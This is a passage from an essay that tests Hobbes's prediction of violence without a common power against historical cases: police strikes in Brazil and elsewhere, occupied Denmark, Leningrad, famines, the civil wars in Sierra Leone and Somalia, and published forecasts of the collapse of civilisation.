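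Some of this violence came from existing quarrels. Taxi drivers led a crowd to the garage of a limousine company that had the sole right to serve the airport, and people set buses on fire. Time blamed most of the damage on a fairly small group of criminals, militant students and separatists, and reported that others joined in once the looting began. Most ordinary citizens did nothing worse than run red lights. These events, in a city of about 2.5 million people, support only a weak version of the Hobbesian model.

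Looters also raided about 400 shops in Liverpool in 1919, when nearly half the city's police were on strike, according to an official report quoted in *The General Preventive Effects of Punishment* (Andenaes, 1966). But *Police Strikes and Conventional Crime* (Pfuhl, 1983), which studied strikes in 11 American cities, found very limited support for the view that a police presence is essential to prevent burglary, robbery and other theft. The study relied on police records, however, and a force on strike may record fewer crimes.

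The Brazilian state of Espírito Santo had a much deadlier strike in February 2017. Its military police, who patrol the streets and answer emergency calls, stopped work for 22 days. *Greves policiais* (Bachett and Caruso, 2025) gives totals of 210 to 224 homicides, depending on who counted. The table uses the civil police union's figures, including an interim count that Dolzan (2017) reported.

| Period | Homicides | Average per day |
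|---|---|---|
| Normal times | | 6 |
| 4–5 February | 25 | 12.5 |
| 6 February | 43 | 43 |
| 7–9 February | 45 | 15 |
| 10–15 February | 36 | 6 |
| 16 February to the end of the strike | 66 | about 7 |

Killings reached seven times their normal level on the third day but returned to about normal within a week, although the strike continued. Soldiers had started patrolling on 6 February, and two days later the government announced an increase to 1,850. The soldiers probably helped, but many residents were also staying indoors, and gangs may have finished their first round of attacks. The figures do not show violence building up as distrust spreads, but nobody can tell from them what would have happened without the soldiers.

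Fear spread more slowly than the violence. Killings were already rising over the first weekend, but middle-class life went on much as usual. On Monday, videos of robberies and shootings circulated, looters raided shops in several towns, and schools, clinics and buses stopped running. These conditions were close to what Hobbes described. Residents organised their own patrols, and on Tuesday crowds gathered outside police barracks to demand that officers go back to work.

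People who were already violent seem to have done much of the killing. Residents of poor districts described a death squad moving between areas, and some suspected it had links to the strikers. *When the State steps down* (Mancha, 2022) finds that homicides ran 45 per cent above average during 29 military police strikes across Brazil. In Fortaleza, where two criminal groups were fighting over the drug trade, suspected gang members accounted for about 70 per cent of the extra deaths in disputed districts during a strike in 2020. *What happens when the police go on strike?* (Aziani, 2022) estimates that this strike raised homicides in the surrounding state of Ceará by 110 to 250 per cent.

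Mancha's explanation is similar to Hobbes's. Neither gang can trust the other to hold back, and both risk less by fighting while the police are away, so both attack. Policing also appears to reduce violence in less extreme conditions. Hjalmarsson (2021) found that violent crime fell after London created its professional police force in 1829, but found no visible fall in property crime.

### Seven months without police in Denmark

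Denmark was without its police for much longer. The German occupiers dissolved the force on 19 September 1944, according to the National Museum of Denmark, and Danish police did not return until the liberation in May 1945. An unarmed watch corps took over, but it could do little unless it caught criminals in the act.

Copenhagen had about ten robberies in 1939 and ten a month in 1943. Andenaes reports that after the Germans removed the police, the number passed 100 a month and kept rising. Thefts reported to insurers increased tenfold or more. Fraud and embezzlement, where the victim usually knows who did it, do not seem to have increased much. People were apparently responding to their chances of getting caught, which fits Hobbes better than the thin veneer idea.

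Copenhagen had roughly a million people, so 100 robberies a month meant one for every 10,000 residents, which is a lot of crime but nothing like a general war. *Crime in Scandinavia during World War II* reports that theft rose in all four countries it covers, including neutral Sweden, and attributes this to inflation, falling wages and shortages, so the lack of police cannot explain the whole Danish increase. The same study finds that homicide convictions stayed at ordinary levels, but convictions are a poor guide to killings in a country without police. In ScienceNordic, the researcher Bak describes the resistance fighting the Germans and their Danish allies, and says Danes often woke to dead bodies in the streets.

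Robbery was still rising, so the Danish case gives some support to the prediction that people behave worse the longer the authorities are absent. But Denmark still had jobs, rationed food and a civil service, and by early 1945 people could reasonably expect the occupation to end soon. Without those advantages, crime might have risen much further.

### Bombing, siege and famine

Bombed cities suffered destruction for years, and people did not know when it would end. After the war, the US Strategic Bombing Survey interviewed more than 3,700 German civilians and more than 3,000 Japanese. It found that bombing made Germans depressed and weary, but that the heaviest bombing did not lower morale much more than moderate bombing did. In Japan, 64 per cent said they had reached a point before the surrender when they felt they could not go on with the war. More than eight million people left Japanese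 cities, many of them to stay with relatives in the countryside.

These people mostly endured the bombing or left, and did not turn on one another. But the interviews dealt mainly with support for the war, so they are weak evidence about theft and assault. The governments also kept their power to punish. Germany had made looting after air raids punishable by death, and the survey credited the police state's power with keeping people at work. Bombed cities therefore show that people can withstand destruction and fear for a long time, but they don't show that people can do without a common power.

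The siege of Leningrad adds a case of extreme hunger. German and Finnish forces cut the city off in September 1941, and the siege lasted until January 1944. In the first winter the daily ration for most people who were not manual workers fell to 125 grams of adulterated bread. Hundreds of thousands of people starved. Crowds attacked bread shops and delivery carts in January 1942, and some people killed others for food or ration cards. By the end of that year the police had arrested about 2,000 people for cannibalism, most of whom had eaten people who were already dead.

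More than two million people were in the city when the siege began, so the arrests involved about one resident in a thousand. The police must have missed many cases, but even ten times as many offenders would have been a small minority. Families and workmates also shared food and looked after the sick. But throughout the siege the city had a ruthless police force and a rationing system, and residents could hope that the Red Army would break through.

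Famines show more clearly what happens to theft as hunger continues. The number of people committed for trial in Ireland rose from about 17,000 in 1845 to about 42,000 in 1849, largely because of offences against property. Some people stole to get fed in prison. The anthropologist Robert Dirks describes three stages in how people respond to famine in *Social Responses during Severe Food Shortages and Famine* (1980). At first people become more active and often share more. As the shortage continues, they save their energy, share only with close relatives, and steal and quarrel more. In the last stage they are too exhausted to do much, and even families may break up.

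Dirks's account suggests that people's generosity in the first days after an earthquake is a poor guide to how they behave in the third month of a famine. It also suggests that violence does not grow indefinitely, because starving people lack the strength for it. But some people usually have enough to eat even in a famine, and they could still fight, especially if they had weapons.

### Civil war and the loss of the state

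People who have lived through a war often become more cooperative afterwards. *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (Bauer, Blattman and colleagues, 2016) reanalysed 16 studies that compared people with more and less exposure to war violence. In a survey of more than 10,000 households in Sierra Leone, people whose households had directly experienced the violence were 6.5 percentage points more likely to attend community meetings. Across all the studies, people with more exposure scored 0.07 to 0.08 standard deviations higher on a combined measure of cooperation, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd.

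In experimental games, the effect on how people treated their own village or group was 0.24 to 0.25 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 60th percentile. The effect on how they treated outsiders was only 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero. Young footballers in Sierra Leone who had seen more violence were more generous to their teammates but not to their opponents, and they received more cards for fouls. Tajikistan was an exception, because neighbours there had fought one another. People there who had suffered more violence were less trusting in a trust game with anonymous people from their own village.

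This is good evidence that violence does not permanently destroy cooperation, but it is a poor test of Hobbes. Most of the researchers collected their data months or years after the fighting had ended. As Bauer and colleagues acknowledge, comparing individuals cannot show what war did to the society as a whole. The least cooperative people may also have been more likely to die or move away. During the war in Sierra Leone, many communities formed armed groups to protect themselves from rebels, so some of the later cooperation may have begun as the kind of confederacy Hobbes expected.

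Somalia is the closest case to a direct test. Its government collapsed when President Siad Barre fled the capital, Mogadishu, in January 1991. Rival militias then fought over the city, and the human rights group Africa Watch estimated that about four months of fighting from November 1991 killed 14,000 people and wounded 27,000. Armed groups also stole food during a famine that killed more than 200,000 people. These years are evidence that severe violence can follow a state's collapse, but the fighters belonged to organised militias, mostly based on clans, and civil war had begun before the government fell.

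Local authorities later filled part of the gap. The political scientist Ken Menkhaus describes how clan elders, religious courts and businesspeople provided some security in *Governance without Government in Somalia* (2006). Under Somali customary law, a killer's relatives owe compensation to the victim's relatives, which gives them a reason to restrain him. In Somaliland, in the north-west, elders agreed on a political settlement at a long conference in Borama in 1993. The economist Peter Leeson found that 14 of 18 measures of welfare were better in the early 2000s than in the last years of Barre's rule (*Better off Stateless*, 2007). That comparison leaves out the terrible early 1990s, and Barre's government had been so brutal that it set a low standard.

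Somalia suggests that people can create a substitute for the state, but that many may die first. Somali clans already had leaders, rules and a way to make members pay compensation for one another's crimes. Strangers in a large city would have to build much of this from nothing.

### What forecasts of collapse assume

In an analysis for the Effective Altruism Forum, Luisa Rodriguez asks whether the collapse of civilisation would lead to human extinction. In one of her scenarios, a pandemic kills half the world's population but leaves buildings and farmland intact. She doubts that food, water and power systems would then fail everywhere, but considers what would happen if they did. Leftover supplies would feed the four billion survivors for several months to a year. She expects armed groups to seize these supplies and kill their competitors or let them starve, until only 10 to 100 million people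 remain. The survivors would then mostly stop fighting, since there would be enough for everyone and fighting would be the greater danger.

Rodriguez knows the research showing that people cooperate after disasters, but she sets it aside because survivors of a collapse would have no reason to expect help. That is a sensible reason to doubt the research, but not evidence for the violence she predicts. She spent one or two hours on this question and lists "speculation" among her sources. Her figures also don't separate deaths by killing from deaths by starvation. She cites an estimate that advanced subsistence farming could support as many as three billion people, so the balance at which she expects fighting to stop might be reached with far more than 100 million people still alive. Much would depend on whether people could grow enough food before supplies ran out. She may have become more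 hopeful since, because a segment of 80,000 Hours' later podcast compilation, *Rebuilding after apocalypse*, is about why she is optimistic that survivors wouldn't turn on one another.

Official American studies of a long power failure offer no better evidence. The most alarming figure comes from a congressional hearing in July 2008 on electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy from a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere that could disable the grid. A congressman described a novel in which 90 per cent of Americans die within a year of such an attack, and asked whether this was realistic. William Graham, who chaired the government's commission on the subject, said the figure was in the correct range. He reasoned that a basically rural economy could support about 30 million people. This is an estimate of how many people could eat, and does not predict how they would treat one another. The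 commission's 2008 report on infrastructure based its discussion of behaviour on past blackouts, hurricanes and terrorist attacks, all of which left the national government in place.

In *Terrorism and the Electric Power Delivery System* (2012), the US National Research Council considered attacks that could black out a large region for weeks or months. It warned of turmoil and widespread fear, but expected hundreds or perhaps thousands of deaths from heat or cold if an attack came during extreme weather. The gap between thousands of deaths and 270 million comes mainly from different assumptions about how much of the country loses power and for how long.

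*The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), a report by the US Office of Technology Assessment, includes a short story in which Charlottesville, Virginia, escapes the bombs but fills with refugees. Relations between the refugees and residents worsen as food runs short. The story is plausible, but its author invented the behaviour it describes.

### The case for expecting severe violence

People can expect severe violence without believing that most people are cruel. Suppose two households each have enough food for 40 days. If relief arrives after 30 days, neither needs the other's food. If the next harvest is 80 days away and there is nothing else to eat, both run out on day 40 however fairly they share, but one could survive by taking the other's food. Ordinary disasters seldom force this choice because help arrives before supplies run out. The shipwrecks, with too few places in the lifeboats,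 came closer to forcing it.

A small number of violent people could make a city extremely dangerous. If 1,000 people in a city of a million each killed one person a month, there would be 12,000 killings in a year, a rate about 50 times Brazil's homicide rate in 2020. Frightened people might then join armed groups for protection, and those groups would have reason to attack one another before they were attacked.

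This is a good argument, especially for large cities that bring in nearly all their food, but its main weakness is that it assumes the amount of food is fixed. People who work together can plant crops, fish, eat grain meant for livestock and move to places with more food, while fighting uses up supplies and keeps people from farming. A household that wins a fight must also guard what it has taken. The most likely bad outcome is therefore rule by militias that fight one another, as in Somalia, rather than a war of every individual against every other.

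### Which conditions matter?

A long national breakdown would change at least six conditions at once. The table shows how well researchers have tested each one.

| Condition | Which way the evidence points | How well tested |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of policing | More theft in many cases, and more killing where armed groups are already in conflict; little change in some American cities | Best tested, but mostly for days or weeks |
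| Duration | Theft kept rising in Denmark; sharing narrows in long famines; new authorities can form over years | A few cases, in which other conditions also changed |
| Scarcity | More theft and less sharing, though most people in Leningrad did not become violent | Well documented, but usually with a state in place |
| Reach | A wider breakdown leaves fewer people able to help from outside; its direct effect on behaviour is unknown | Hardly tested separately |
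| No expectation of rescue | Probably more hoarding and seizing, because sharing may no longer save everyone | Hardly tested directly |
| Prior division | More violence, mostly along existing lines, as in the Kantō massacre and Tajikistan | Many cases, but few careful comparisons |

Testing these conditions one at a time may not be enough, because two together can have an effect that neither has alone. In the sharing game, survivors without police can still do best by sharing if they trust each other enough. Suppose scarcity raises the payoff for robbing someone who shares from 3 points to 5, while mutual sharing still brings 4. If working police impose a 3-point penalty, sharing remains the better choice whatever the other person does. If food is scarce and there are no police, seizing is better whatever the other person does.

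Without a government, neighbours can still penalise a thief by refusing to help, and a patrol or a council of elders can punish one. In a breakdown lasting months, much would depend on whether people could organise such penalties before food ran out, and whether the enforcers would protect outsiders as well as their own group.
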